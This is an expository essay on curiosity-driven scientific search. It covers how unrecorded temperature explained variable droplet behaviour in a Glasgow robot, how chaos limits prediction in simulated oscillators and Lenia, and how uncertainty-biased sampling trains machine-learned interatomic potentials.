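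The researchers had expected roughly the same range of behaviour each time, so they looked for a cause in the chemicals, the robot's procedure, the tracking software and the experimental conditions. They had pH measurements of the water from that summer, but no record of the temperature. Earlier published work on these droplets had not recorded or controlled it either. They concluded that a change in room temperature was the most probable cause.

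They then changed the temperature deliberately, in the runs shown in the table. With goal exploration, warming the room by 4.4°C raised the number of active experiments from 93 to 395. This shows that temperature matters, but the explanation of the original third run is still an inference, because nobody can now find out how warm the room was. Part of the difference may have come from the algorithm itself. Each run builds on its own early results, so runs can differ even at a constant temperature. The standard deviation in coverage was about seven times as large for goal exploration as for random search.

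With random recipes, the same warming raised the average number of active experiments per run only from 19.3 to 28.7, which was not statistically significant with three runs at each temperature. Grizou and colleagues go too far in concluding that random search could not have revealed the temperature effect. Over three runs, 58 of 3,000 experiments were active in the cooler room and 86 of 3,000 in the warmer one. If each random recipe counts as an independent trial, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, enough to raise suspicion. But someone would first have had to think of sorting the results by temperature, whereas goal exploration made the change obvious to people who were not looking for it.

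The algorithm did not detect the anomaly, because it started each run with no data to compare the third run with, and temperature was not among its variables. It still adapted to the temperature. In the two runs that Grizou and colleagues compared in detail, it used more pentanol in the cooler room. They suggest that the extra pentanol made up for slower dissolving. The algorithm could adapt because the temperature stayed nearly constant within each run, but its data did not show that a different recipe would work better on a warmer day.

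Researchers also worked out the chemistry by measuring the oils in the water over time. All of the oils dissolved faster in a warmer dish. In the recipe they studied most closely, an early burst of movement coincided with pentanol dissolving, and a later, smoother movement depended mainly on the breakdown of diethyl phthalate. The droplets' top speed rose from less than 5 mm/s at about 22°C to as much as 25 mm/s at about 28°C.

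### Variation that a thermometer would explain

Until someone measures it, a variable such as temperature looks like irreducible noise. For a recipe $p$ with speed $y$ in a room whose temperature $T$ varies, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid p)=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid p,T)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_T\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid p,T]\big).$$

The first part is the variation that remains at a fixed temperature, and the second comes from changes in temperature. Suppose a recipe averages 1 mm/s at 22°C and 9 mm/s at 28°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/s at either temperature, and half the runs happen at each. The first part is then 0.25 and the second is 16. A chemist who doesn't record the temperature sees an average of 5 mm/s with a standard deviation of about 4, and more runs of the same kind will not reduce that spread. Recording the temperature would let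 the chemist explain nearly all of it.

The real droplets behaved much like this. Grizou and colleagues selected 25 recipes and ran each one 140 times at temperatures from 17 to 30°C. Some recipes hardly responded to temperature, while others changed abruptly. One of them barely moved below 22°C and sped up steeply at around 25°C. From videos of that recipe alone, a program could estimate the room temperature with a typical error of about 0.66°C. What would have looked like poor reproducibility was regular enough to serve as a thermometer. (The researchers tried every combination of ten video measurements on all 25 recipes and reported this result for one of them, so the other recipes are probably worse thermometers.)

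If the temperature had varied within a run, a filter against noise would have steered the robot away from this recipe. Rewards designed to discount the noisy television also fade when an unrecorded variable causes the error, and a quality gate that blocked recipes with inconsistent results would have excluded the most temperature-sensitive ones first. Each filter would have made the discovery less likely even though it was working as intended.

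A plain prediction-error reward would have kept the robot on the sensitive recipe, collecting hundreds of runs at different times of day. Those are the data needed to find a temperature effect, but they would have been useless without temperature readings. The simplest precaution is to record conditions that the algorithm does not use. The Glasgow team later mounted a sensor on the robot and logged the temperature before each experiment, which used none of the experimental budget. No laboratory can record everything, however, so the program should report a recipe with persistent scatter to the researchers before dropping it, much as the Oak Ridge team proposed using a second instrument when error persists.

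### Repeats and what they cost

Repeated runs can show how much of the variation in a set of results comes from the recipes. If a laboratory runs each recipe $r$ times, the differences among runs of the same recipe give an estimate of the variance within recipes, $\sigma_w^2$. The averages for the recipes then vary by

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{r},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the real variance between recipes. Suppose that a laboratory runs every recipe twice, finds a variance within recipes of 1, and finds that the averages have a variance of 4.5. The variance between recipes is then 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. If it had run each recipe only once, it would have found a total variance of 5 and could not have divided it.

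Repeating a recipe uses experiments that could have tested new ones. With 1,000 experiments, a laboratory can try 1,000 recipes once, 500 twice or 200 five times. The Glasgow robot routinely ran 300 experiments a day, so one exploration run took more than three days. The 3,500 runs of the 25 selected recipes would have taken nearly twelve days.

The robot could still have repeated some experiments. Goal exploration matched the coverage of random search after 128 experiments, so the robot could have run each of those recipes seven times and still used fewer than 1,000 experiments. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, it had covered most of the reachable space after about 300 experiments, which left enough experiments to repeat each one twice. The program could also repeat only the results that enlarge the explored area, since chance is most likely to have exaggerated those.

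Timing matters as much as the number of repeats. The robot could start another experiment within two minutes, too soon for the room's temperature to change much. Immediate repeats during the slow third run would have agreed with one another and confirmed that the droplets were slow. A laboratory has to spread its repeats over days to expose a slowly changing variable.

A less demanding option is to run one sensitive reference recipe at regular intervals. Running it once in every 20 experiments would take up 5 per cent of the experimental budget. If temperature was the cause, a recipe like the droplet thermometer would have shown in 2016 that something had changed between the second run and the third. That would have ruled out the algorithm merely choosing worse recipes, though it would not have identified temperature as the cause.

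### Later chemistry robots

Chemists have since built several machines that search for variety or surprise, and they deal with unreliable results in different ways. One of them, AI-EDISON, works in controlled surroundings. Jiang and colleagues described it in 2022 in *An artificial intelligence enabled chemical synthesis robot for exploration and optimization*. It searches for varied gold nanoparticles, sorts them into classes by the wavelengths of light they absorb, and keeps the highest-scoring experiment in each class as a parent for new recipes. A lucky measurement could hold that place until another experiment beat it, so stable conditions are important. According to the review *Intelligent Systems for Inorganic Nanomaterial Synthesis*, the robot's main components sit in a temperature-controlled chamber to limit the environment's effect on results. The chamber removes a source of apparent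 noise, but it also prevents the kind of accident that led to the droplet discovery.

Other systems look for the unexpected directly. *The rise of automated curiosity-driven discoveries in chemistry* (Bustillo, Laino and Rodrigues, 2023) describes a program that began with ten random versions of a three-component reaction, then chose the versions with the most uncertain yields. After ten rounds, it also weighed predicted yield. Another search favoured experiments whose spectra differed strongly from those of the starting materials, and led to previously unknown cobalt complexes. A contaminated sample could also score well on that measure.

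In their review, Bustillo and colleagues draw on a distinction that Cronin, one of the droplet researchers, proposed with others in 2019. A result is "new" if nobody has observed it before but someone could have predicted it, and "novel" if nobody could have predicted it either. By this definition, a result that never recurs can be novel. Bustillo and colleagues also recommend using anomaly-detection software to find unknown phenomena, and note that chemists already use it to identify faulty instruments. An alarm from such software would therefore not show whether the chemistry or the equipment was unusual.

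In *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data*, Mehr, Caramelli and Cronin (2023) describe a program that uses all the data, including negative results, and attaches a confidence value to each conclusion. In such a system, a failed repeat can lower confidence in a discovery without erasing the first result. But the calculation can account for room temperature only if someone has included it.

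The clearest rule for repeats comes from a laboratory in Liverpool that does not use a curiosity reward. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) had robots carry samples between a synthesis machine, a mass spectrometer and a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer. In a search for molecules that assemble themselves into larger structures, a reaction had to pass a test on both spectrometers. Two of 18 combinations passed, and the system automatically repeated each six times. It then used the repeated samples to test whether the structures could hold smaller molecules.

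Requiring two instruments to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also filter out real results. In the same study, one sample passed the NMR test but failed the mass spectrometry test because none of the expected ions appeared, so it did not qualify for repeats. Dai and colleagues noticed it later in the saved data. They have tried to grow crystals of the product by hand to determine its structure, so far without success.

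## Simulated oscillators and the pull of chaotic behaviour

The experimenter might have explained the slow droplets by measuring temperature, but in a chaotic system, prediction fails even when the experimenter knows the exact laws and records every variable. Such a system is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same result. Prediction fails because no instrument measures the starting state exactly, and even a tiny error soon leads to a very different result.

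### How far ahead one can predict

While the error in a prediction is still small, it grows on average as

$$e(t) = e_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error and $\lambda$ the growth rate. The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches the largest value the experimenter will tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon:

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{tolerance}/e_0)}{\lambda}.$$

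If the growth rate is 0.5 per minute, the tolerance 0.1 and the initial error 0.001, the prediction horizon is about 9.2 minutes. A tenfold better measurement extends it only to 13.8 minutes, because each tenfold improvement adds 4.6 minutes.

Averaging many readings of the starting state can improve the measurement. If the errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many readings.

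| Readings of the starting state | Initial error | Horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 18.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 23.0 |

A curious machine can therefore go on learning a little about a chaotic system, which it can't do with television noise, but each further gain takes many more readings. The first 100 readings extend its prediction horizon as much as the next 9,900, so a reward for learning progress would fade. To predict an hour ahead, the machine would need about $10^{22}$ readings.

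A prediction-error reward depends heavily on how far ahead the program predicts. One minute ahead, the initial error of 0.001 has grown only to 0.0016, so the reward is tiny. An hour ahead, predictions of the exact state are little better than guesses and will not improve, so the chaotic system is in practice another noisy television.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable, however. Summer will be warmer than winter, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. A program may quickly learn to predict a chaotic system's long-run averages, but it will never learn to predict the system's exact state at a much later time.

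### Letting a network describe the behaviour

Physicists in Chicago and Texas searched simulated oscillators for unknown behaviour, first in a preprint, Falk, Roach and colleagues' *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors* (2022), and then in a revised paper, *Curiosity-driven search for novel nonequilibrium behaviors* (2024). They used the Kuramoto model, in which each oscillator resembles a clock hand that turns at its own speed while the other hands pull on it:

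$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{K}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle, or phase, of oscillator $i$, $\omega_i$ is its natural speed, $N$ is the number of oscillators and $K$ is the strength of the pull. The oscillators turn independently if the pull is weak and synchronise if it is strong.

The Glasgow chemists decided in advance to describe their droplets by speed and number. Falk and colleagues wanted a method for systems where nobody knows which quantities to measure. Researchers have to see varied behaviour before they can choose good measures, but they need a measure to search for that variety. Falk and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the description during the search.

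The program begins by simulating 200 random settings. It takes seven snapshots from the last 3 per cent of each run and counts how many oscillators in each snapshot fall into each of seven ranges of position relative to the average. The counts form a 7-by-7 image. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them, reduces the image to two numbers, which serve as coordinates in the behaviour space. The program then searches by random goal exploration, as with the droplet robot. It draws each target from the smallest box that contains all the results so far, and tries to reach it by slightly changing the settings of the earlier run that came closest. It retrains the network after every 100 runs, so the behaviour space changes during the search.

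The preprint also suggested searching by choosing behaviours that the network reconstructs badly. That would have been close to a prediction-error reward, and chaotic runs could have kept earning it because they are hard to compress. The corresponding passage in the published paper instead suggests targeting sparsely sampled parts of the behaviour space or their edges.

### Why desynchronised states get more than their share

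The first test had 33 oscillators and one adjustable setting, the coupling $K$, which ranged from 0 to 2. The oscillators were desynchronised below a coupling of about 0.13 and almost completely synchronised above about 0.34. Choosing $K$ at random would therefore produce desynchronised oscillators in 6.5 per cent of runs and synchronised ones in 83 per cent. As the search went on, it shifted further towards weak coupling. Falk and colleagues took an even split between desynchronised, intermediate and synchronised runs as the ideal, and every version of the search came closer to it than random choice did.

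Randomness may partly explain the shift. In this model the program drew new starting phases and natural speeds for every run, so desynchronised runs differed by chance, while synchronised runs looked nearly alike. These chance differences can spread desynchronised states over more of the behaviour space. The more of that space they occupy, the more often a search that draws its targets evenly from it will visit them. According to the preprint, desynchronised states in the next model took up a larger share of the compressed space than of the parameter space. Goal exploration can therefore favour variable outcomes even without a reward for surprise.

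Here the bias was useful, because random choice undersampled the desynchronised state. But it can't have dominated the search, because by the researchers' measure, a search that spent more than about five sixths of its runs on desynchronised oscillators would have scored worse than random choice.

The best performer in this test was a random projection, which learns nothing and simply multiplies the 49 numbers in the image by fixed random weights. It beat even the versions that kept retraining. Falk and colleagues called this surprising and concluded that the raw output already had enough structure to separate the behaviours. Much of that structure came from how they had prepared the data. Measuring positions relative to the average removed the rotation of the whole group, and counting oscillators removed their identities. The random scatter may also have helped, because a random projection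 keeps it, while an autoencoder limited to two numbers tends to discard it. In this test, anything that spread desynchronised runs out more was likely to improve the score.

The second model had two populations of 16 identical oscillators and two adjustable settings. It can produce chimeras, states in which one population synchronises while the other does not, even though the two are identical. By the researchers' boundaries, chimeras occupy only about 1.8 per cent of the range of settings, so 1,600 random runs would contain fewer than 30 of them. The search concentrated on the narrow strip where chimeras occur. It also learned to separate stable chimeras from "breathing" ones, whose coherence rises and falls. For this model, the search used the same starting phases in every run, so fresh randomness can't explain the concentration.

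### A behaviour that theory could explain

The third model had three populations of ten oscillators, nine coupling strengths and a phase offset, which shifts the angle at which the oscillators pull on one another. Trying just three values of each of these ten settings would have taken 59,049 simulations. The search used 4,000, including 800 random ones at the start. Falk and colleagues sorted the results into ten groups and looked at a typical run from each. They could interpret most of the groups using earlier work on such models, but one did not fit any known category.

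In this "chiral breather", the oscillators within each population were synchronized. Two of the populations were also synchronized with each other, but the third rotated at a different rate, so the coherence of the whole system rose and fell periodically.

The researchers then asked whether a simpler model with two populations could do the same. Let $\psi$ be the phase difference between the populations, $K_{11}$ and $K_{22}$ the coupling within each, $K$ the coupling between them, and $\beta$ a quarter turn minus the phase offset. If each population is perfectly synchronised, their equation reduces to

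$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -(K_{11}-K_{22})\cos\beta - 2K\sin\beta\,\sin\psi .$$

The second term can cancel the first only if it is large enough. When $|K_{11}-K_{22}|$ is smaller than $2K\tan\beta$, the populations settle at a fixed distance apart. When the difference is larger, the right-hand side never reaches zero, so one population keeps overtaking the other and the system breathes. Simulations of 32 oscillators changed from one behaviour to the other as the formula predicted.

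This is stronger evidence of a discovery than a high diversity score. The researchers reported that every version of the search filled more of the behaviour space than random choice, but scattered chaotic runs can fill space too. They also compared all the methods in the space the trained network had learned, which may have favoured that network. The evidence for the chiral breather doesn't depend on the diversity score, because the breather is regular and follows from the equations.

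### Asking for complicated behaviour

The last model had ten populations of ten oscillators, a phase offset, and a hundred coupling strengths that had to add up to 1. A first search of 4,000 runs found several interesting behaviours, but in many of them only one population did anything complicated. Falk and colleagues had already seen such behaviour in the smaller model and no longer considered it new. The program could not take this into account, because a behaviour familiar to the researchers could still be far from the other results in its behaviour space.

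They therefore added human scoring, an idea borrowed from an earlier search of artificial-life patterns. They froze the network from the first search, sorted that search's results into 15 clusters and looked at one typical run from each. They scored a cluster 0 if the oscillators were synchronised or nearly so, 0.5 if one population behaved in a complicated way, and 1 if several did. A second search then began from the runs in the top-scoring clusters. The program assigned each new run to one of the old clusters and kept it with a probability equal to that cluster's score. It learned a new behaviour space from the runs it kept.

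After 3,200 accepted runs, the researchers again sorted the results into 15 groups. Many involved several populations, and the researchers described the patterns in at least five of the groups as chaotic. The search had succeeded by their own criterion, because they had asked for complicated behaviour in several populations at once, and such behaviour is often chaotic. This differs from the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent finds something its designers never wanted.

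The scores did not distinguish chaotic complexity from regular complexity. The chiral breather, which led to a formula, would also have qualified under the same rule. If the researchers had wanted more behaviours of that kind, a stream of chaotic runs would have distracted them. The results don't show whether the search oversampled chaos, since judging that would require knowing how common chaos is among all the model's complicated behaviours.

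Falk and colleagues also give no growth rate for the patterns they call chaotic. They could have measured one by repeating a run with slightly different starting phases and recording how fast the two runs separated. Their description of the behaviour comes from the end of a long run, when even a slow separation could have grown large. Over the 750 time units of their simulations, a growth rate of only 0.05 would multiply a small difference by about $2\times10^{16}$ if nothing limited it. Two runs of the same chaotic kind can therefore end in quite different snapshots, which a search might count as two discoveries.

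Averaging many snapshots would reduce this problem. Suppose the coherence of a chaotic run fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single snapshot will usually give a value between 0.1 and 0.9, but the average of 100 independent snapshots will usually lie between 0.46 and 0.54. If runs were described by these averages, those with the same kind of chaos would lie close together in the behaviour space, and the search would be less likely to collect hundreds of them. But averaging also hides regular motion such as breathing, unless the description includes how the coherence changes over time.

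### What fills a badly chosen behaviour space

Falk and colleagues adapted their method from searches for artificial life. Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, explored Lenia, a simulated grid whose cells take values between 0 and 1 and change according to the cells around them. Some patterns die out, and others spread over the whole grid. The most sought-after patterns, which the researchers call "animals", stay in one place or travel across the grid as a compact shape.

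The searches differed only in their behaviour space. Each had 5,000 runs, the first 1,000 of them random. One space used five hand-picked statistics, such as total activity and symmetry. Patterns that spread over the grid took up most of this space, so most of the targets fell there, and the search found fewer kinds of animals than searches with learned spaces. Autoencoders had the opposite bias because they blur fine detail and mainly record the overall shape that distinguishes one animal from another.

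In Lenia, using an untrained network as the behaviour space did no better than choosing settings at random, so the success of the random projection with oscillators doesn't carry over to every system. The oscillator program worked from 49 carefully prepared numbers, whereas each Lenia image had 65,536 cells, many of which change when an animal moves to another part of the grid.

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, compared searches in five behaviour spaces for Lenia. Each search found great variety in its own space and little in the other four. The clearest failure was in a space designed to describe textures in general, which the search filled with vertical stripes of every width. Stripes are regular, so a filter against noise would not have removed them. They were an easy way to vary the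 space's measurements, which did not capture what the researchers meant by texture.

A single network that kept learning during the search didn't solve this, because its description of the patterns hardly changed after the first 200. Etcheverry and colleagues instead let the program grow a tree of networks. When a network stops improving, the program freezes it, divides its patterns into two groups and trains a new network on each. A program that followed learning progress would turn to other patterns, but this one adds capacity, which is the right response if the old network was too simple. If the patterns are mostly noise, however, the new networks will soon stop improving too, and the program may keep dividing noise into smaller groups.

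People can steer this search by scoring the branches of the tree. In the test, a classifier simulated the person and gave about six scores after each of the 11 divisions, or roughly 66 in all. That was enough to increase the variety in whichever kind of pattern the simulated user preferred. A longer search without scores found creatures that emit smaller patterns, settling an open question about whether Lenia contained any. The oscillator researchers took their human scoring from this work.

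Chaotic patterns could also inflate the apparent variety in Lenia. Reinke and colleagues therefore counted a pattern as an animal only if a single connected shape contained at least 80 per cent of the activity and was present in both of the last two steps. This rule excludes patterns that change drastically between steps, but it applies only to the count of animals, not to the search. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) builds a similar preference into the search through a score that favours patterns whose activity stays concentrated, because most settings easily lead to patterns that explode across the grid or collapse.

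In all these searches, the program chooses the settings and then waits for the result. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that intervenes while Lenia is running. At each step it can add or remove a little activity at one place, and it must keep the total near a target. Each intervention reduces the reward, so the agent does best by creating a pattern that maintains the right amount of activity by itself. The researchers then tested each pattern by leaving it alone for 5,000 steps. Many survived as compact shapes, although the reward did not depend on shape.

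Frequent intervention also makes the prediction horizon less of an obstacle. At a growth rate of 0.5 per minute, an error grows by 65 per cent between readings a minute apart, so a program that can correct the system every minute doesn't need to predict its state an hour ahead. The penalty for intervening also makes patterns that need constant correction less rewarding, and these probably include many chaotic patterns.

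Etcheverry and Oudeyer also helped search simulated gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* describes a network's behaviour as navigation through an abstract space. The program explores this space by setting itself goals. The paper calls such spaces "observer-dependent". As with the stripes in Lenia, what counts as varied behaviour depends on the space the researcher chose.

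### Oscillating reactions in the laboratory

The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction is the closest chemical counterpart to these simulations. Bromate oxidises malonic acid with the help of a metal catalyst, and the mixture alternates between colours. In a stirred tank with a steady supply of fresh chemicals, the oscillations can become chaotic at certain flow rates. A curiosity-driven machine that controlled the flow might favour those rates.

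No documented case of this has come to light, but neither has any curiosity-driven search of the reaction, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety. Most of the equipment for such a search is already available. Chang, de Planque and Zauner (2018), in *Towards Functional Droplet Architectures*, tested different recipes in rows of droplets under oil and analysed the images automatically. They wanted chemical waves to pass from one droplet to the next, but none did with variations of the usual recipe. *A programmable hybrid digital chemical information processor based on the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction* describes a grid of small reactors in which a robot adds the chemicals and a computer sets the speed of each stirrer, but the grid is designed to perform calculations. In *Coalescence of multiple pairs of levitated droplets using dual-side phased arrays*, sound waves hold droplets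 of the ingredients in the air and merge them one after another to start the reaction.

Falk and colleagues say their program could control a real experiment directly, but they leave open what this would cost and how well it would work if the instruments recorded only part of the system. The University of Chicago's *developing artificial curiosity algorithms* describes a project with a similar aim, inspired by fluids whose components draw energy from their surroundings.

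A machine of this kind would need to distinguish chaos from noise, and repeated runs can help. If small differences in a reaction grow at a rate of 0.5 per minute and two runs start 0.001 apart, a precise enough instrument will show a difference of about 0.003 after two minutes, 0.007 after four and 0.055 after eight. Detector noise would make the runs differ by a roughly constant amount from the first reading.

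The two diagnoses call for different responses. Averaging or a better detector reduces the noise, but it extends the forecast of a chaotic reaction by only a few minutes. Better control of the recipe has the same limit. If the concentrations vary enough to make the initial difference 0.01, two runs will differ noticeably after 4.6 minutes, and a tenfold improvement in the pumps will only double that time. A program that required repeated runs to match in every detail would reject the reaction as irreproducible. It could instead compare the growth rates or the range of colours the mixture passes through, which can agree between runs even when the timing of each colour change does not.

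## Models of atomic forces and the pull of unstable structures

When chemists simulate atoms, the measurement is often a quantum calculation, which, unlike a laboratory instrument, gives the same result every time for the same arrangement of atoms. A curiosity-driven program therefore encounters almost no noise, but it can still waste calculations on broken molecules and overlapping atoms.

The program's task is to build a machine-learned interatomic potential, a fast model of the forces between atoms. The model predicts the energy $E$ of an arrangement from the positions of the atoms, and the force on atom $i$ is the downhill slope of that energy:

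$$F_i = -\nabla_i E .$$

With these forces, a computer can move the atoms forward in tiny time steps, a method called molecular dynamics. Researchers train the model on energies and forces from quantum calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how the electrons hold the atoms together. DFT itself is too slow for long simulations of many atoms. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes a model of silver iodide that needed only 39 DFT calculations on a 48-atom cell. Its developers then simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond and reproduced the sudden rise in the mobility of silver between 400 and 450 K.

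### Disagreement among models

Someone has to choose which structures to calculate. In active learning, a program runs a simulation with the current model, scores the structures that turn up, sends the highest-scoring ones to DFT and retrains the model on the results. A common score is the disagreement within an ensemble, typically three to eight models that start from different random weights or train on different parts of the data. If model $m$ predicts the energy $E_m$ and the average prediction is $\bar E$, the disagreement of $M$ models is

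$$\sigma_E^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(E_m-\bar E)^2 .$$

The models agree close to the training data, because they have all fitted the same results, and their predictions differ more further away. Their disagreement is therefore a rough estimate of reducible uncertainty. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, several recent comparisons found only a weak correlation between disagreement and the true error.

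Uncertainty from missing data matters much more for these models than noise does, according to *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2021). Density functional theory (DFT) has errors too, but they are the same each time. As *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* points out, a learned potential inherits those errors, and its uncertainty estimates cover only its error relative to the method that supplied the training data.

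The remedies for the noisy-TV problem don't help here, because there is almost no noise to discount. The models learn a lot from a calculation on two overlapping atoms, so even a program rewarded for learning would choose it, though what they learn may be of no use to a chemist. The program also won't run out of such structures soon, because most random displacements stretch or squeeze some bond. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues note that structures that are both varied and plausible become harder to find as the number of atoms grows.

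These structures can also make the model worse. Suppose two atoms almost overlap and repel each other with a force of 100 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström). A 1 per cent error in that force is 1 eV/Å. If the model's typical error elsewhere is 0.05 eV/Å, this one force adds as much to the total squared error as 400 ordinary forces. Training will then reduce this error while making the model less accurate on forces that matter in a real simulation.

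### Simulations pushed towards uncertainty

An ordinary simulation spends most of its time near structures the model already knows. Several groups have therefore added a force that pushes the atoms towards disagreement. Van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, run the simulation on an altered energy,

$$E_{\text{biased}} = E - \tau\,\sigma_E ,$$

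so that uncertain structures look more stable than the model predicts. The program adjusts $\tau$ to keep the extra force at a chosen fraction of the ordinary one, usually between 0.05 and 0.25. When the models disagree too much about the force on some atom, the simulation stops and DFT calculates that structure.

Van der Oord and colleagues tested several bias strengths on a short chain of polyethylene glycol, starting from 20 known structures. They judged each model by running 100 ordinary simulations with it and recording how soon any bond length left its normal range. At a bias of 0.20, the program needed about a tenth as many exploratory steps as without bias to produce a model that was stable for a million steps in all 100 runs. At 0.25, the atoms reached structures of extremely high energy, many unphysical structures entered the training set, and the resulting model performed poorly.

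The tenfold saving was in simulation steps, which take little computation. With a bias of up to 0.20, the program still needed about 80 rounds of new calculations to reach that stability, as it did with no bias. The best setting was also close to the harmful one, and a researcher with a new molecule wouldn't know in advance where the gap between them lies.

The bias also led the simulation to useful structures. In a slightly longer chain, it reached low-energy shapes in which the two ends of the molecule form hydrogen bonds. Ordinary simulations rarely reach these shapes. A model trained on ordinary simulations at 500 K had an energy error of 0.31 eV on them, compared with 0.05 eV on its usual test set. Adding data from a simulation at 800 K didn't reduce the error on these shapes.

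Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, put a ceiling on the bias. If $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the energies predicted by eight networks, divided by the square root of the number of atoms, their formula amounts to

$$E_{\text{bias}} = A\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho^2}{2B^2}\right)-1\right].$$

The bias never lowers the energy by more than $A$, however much the networks disagree. For the small molecule glycine, $A$ was 15.4 kcal/mol (about 0.67 eV), and the program raised it by 15 per cent if a simulation ran for a long time without finding a structure that was uncertain enough. A structure with a predicted energy 5 eV above the minimum would still be more than 4 eV above it after the bias, so the simulation would not reach it.

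If the width $B$ is too small, the forces become large enough to disrupt the simulation. The researchers also left the bias off until the fifteenth round, because networks with little training data might have sent the atoms into unphysical structures.

The paper reports where the new data lay, but not how many structures were unphysical. The biased runs at 350 K collected 289 structures in a high-energy region of interest, compared with 105 from unbiased runs at the same temperature. Heating the molecule to 600 K without biasing gave 290, but took many more simulation steps. At 1,000 K the number rose to 394, but the simulations left gaps among the low-energy structures.

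The bias had a clearer advantage over heating in acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. In half a nanosecond at 350 K, Kulichenko and colleagues saw 90 jumps with the bias and none without it. Heating the molecule to 620 K without the bias produced 48 jumps, but it also made the other bonds they examined vibrate more widely. The bias left those vibrations almost unchanged because the networks had already learned them.

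On a test set of glycine structures close to equilibrium, the model trained on unbiased runs at 350 K had an error about 0.005 eV lower than the others. A chemist who only needs to model structures like these would do slightly better without the bias.

### How much a thermal weight excludes

Physics offers a natural way to penalise implausible structures. At temperature $T$, the probability of a structure relative to the one with the lowest energy is

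$$w = e^{-\Delta E/kT},$$

where $\Delta E$ is its energy above the minimum and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, $kT$ is 0.0259 eV, so a structure 1 eV above the minimum has a weight of $e^{-38.7}$, or about $10^{-17}$.

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues use this weight in a search that needs no simulation. The program starts from a known structure, displaces the atoms slightly and then adjusts the displacement step by step to maximise

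$$p(X)\,\sigma_F^2(X),$$

where $p$ is the thermal probability of structure $X$ according to its predicted energy, and $\sigma_F^2$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the forces.

With $kT$ set to its value at 300 K, the weight would end the exploration. For a structure 1 eV above the minimum to score as high as one at the minimum, $\sigma_F^2$ would have to be about $6\times10^{16}$ times as large, so the disagreement would have to be about 250 million times as large. In their test on ammonia, the researchers therefore set $kT$ to 20 kcal/mol, equivalent to about 10,000 K.

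| Energy above the minimum | Weight at 300 K | Weight at 1,000 K | Weight at about 10,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 eV | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 eV | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 0.3 |
| 5 eV | $10^{-84}$ | $6\times10^{-26}$ | 0.003 |

At the highest temperature, a structure at 1 eV needs a disagreement only 1.8 times as wide as one at the energy minimum, and a structure at 5 eV needs one 18 times as wide. The "temperature" now sets how much risk the search takes and is unrelated to the conditions of any experiment.

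The ammonia test began with 78 structures and added 30 in each round. With the first models, every simulation ended with atoms colliding or flying apart. By the third generation, 83 per cent of runs were stable, compared with 63 per cent for models trained on randomly distorted structures. The weighted search also reduced the error in the energy needed to turn the molecule inside out, from about 0.04 eV to less than 0.01 eV after one round.

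But the weight kept the search in the useful region only temporarily. As the models learned the low-energy structures, their disagreement there fell, and later rounds sampled higher and higher energies. A search like this also needs a rule for when to stop.

The size of the molecule also matters, because the formula gives the weight of one structure and ignores how many structures share the same energy. If each vibration behaves like a classical spring, it holds an average potential energy of $kT/2$. Ammonia has four atoms and six vibrations, which hold a total of about 0.08 eV at 300 K, so 1 eV is far outside the normal range. Alanine dipeptide, a common test molecule, has 22 atoms and 60 vibrations, which hold an average total of 0.78 eV, and about one structure in fifteen is more than 1 eV above the minimum. A limit of 1 eV on the total energy would exclude ordinary structures of the larger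 molecule. It could also let through a structure in which most of that energy is in one badly stretched bond.

### Limits on curiosity

Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, avoid the problem of size by comparing each structure with ordinary snapshots of the same material. Let $u$ be the number of standard deviations by which its uncertainty exceeds the average of the snapshots, and $e$ the same for its predicted energy. The program selects the structure with probability

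$$P=\tfrac12\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{u-2}{\sqrt{0.2}}\right)\right]\times
\begin{cases}1 & e\le 1\\ e^{-2.01(e-1)} & e>1.\end{cases}$$

The first factor rises from almost 0 at $u=1$ to 0.999 at $u=3$ and then levels off at 1. The second falls to 0.018 at $e=3$ and 0.0003 at $e=5$. Extreme uncertainty therefore can't make up for an absurd energy. In the product used by Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues, a large enough disagreement can always make up for it.

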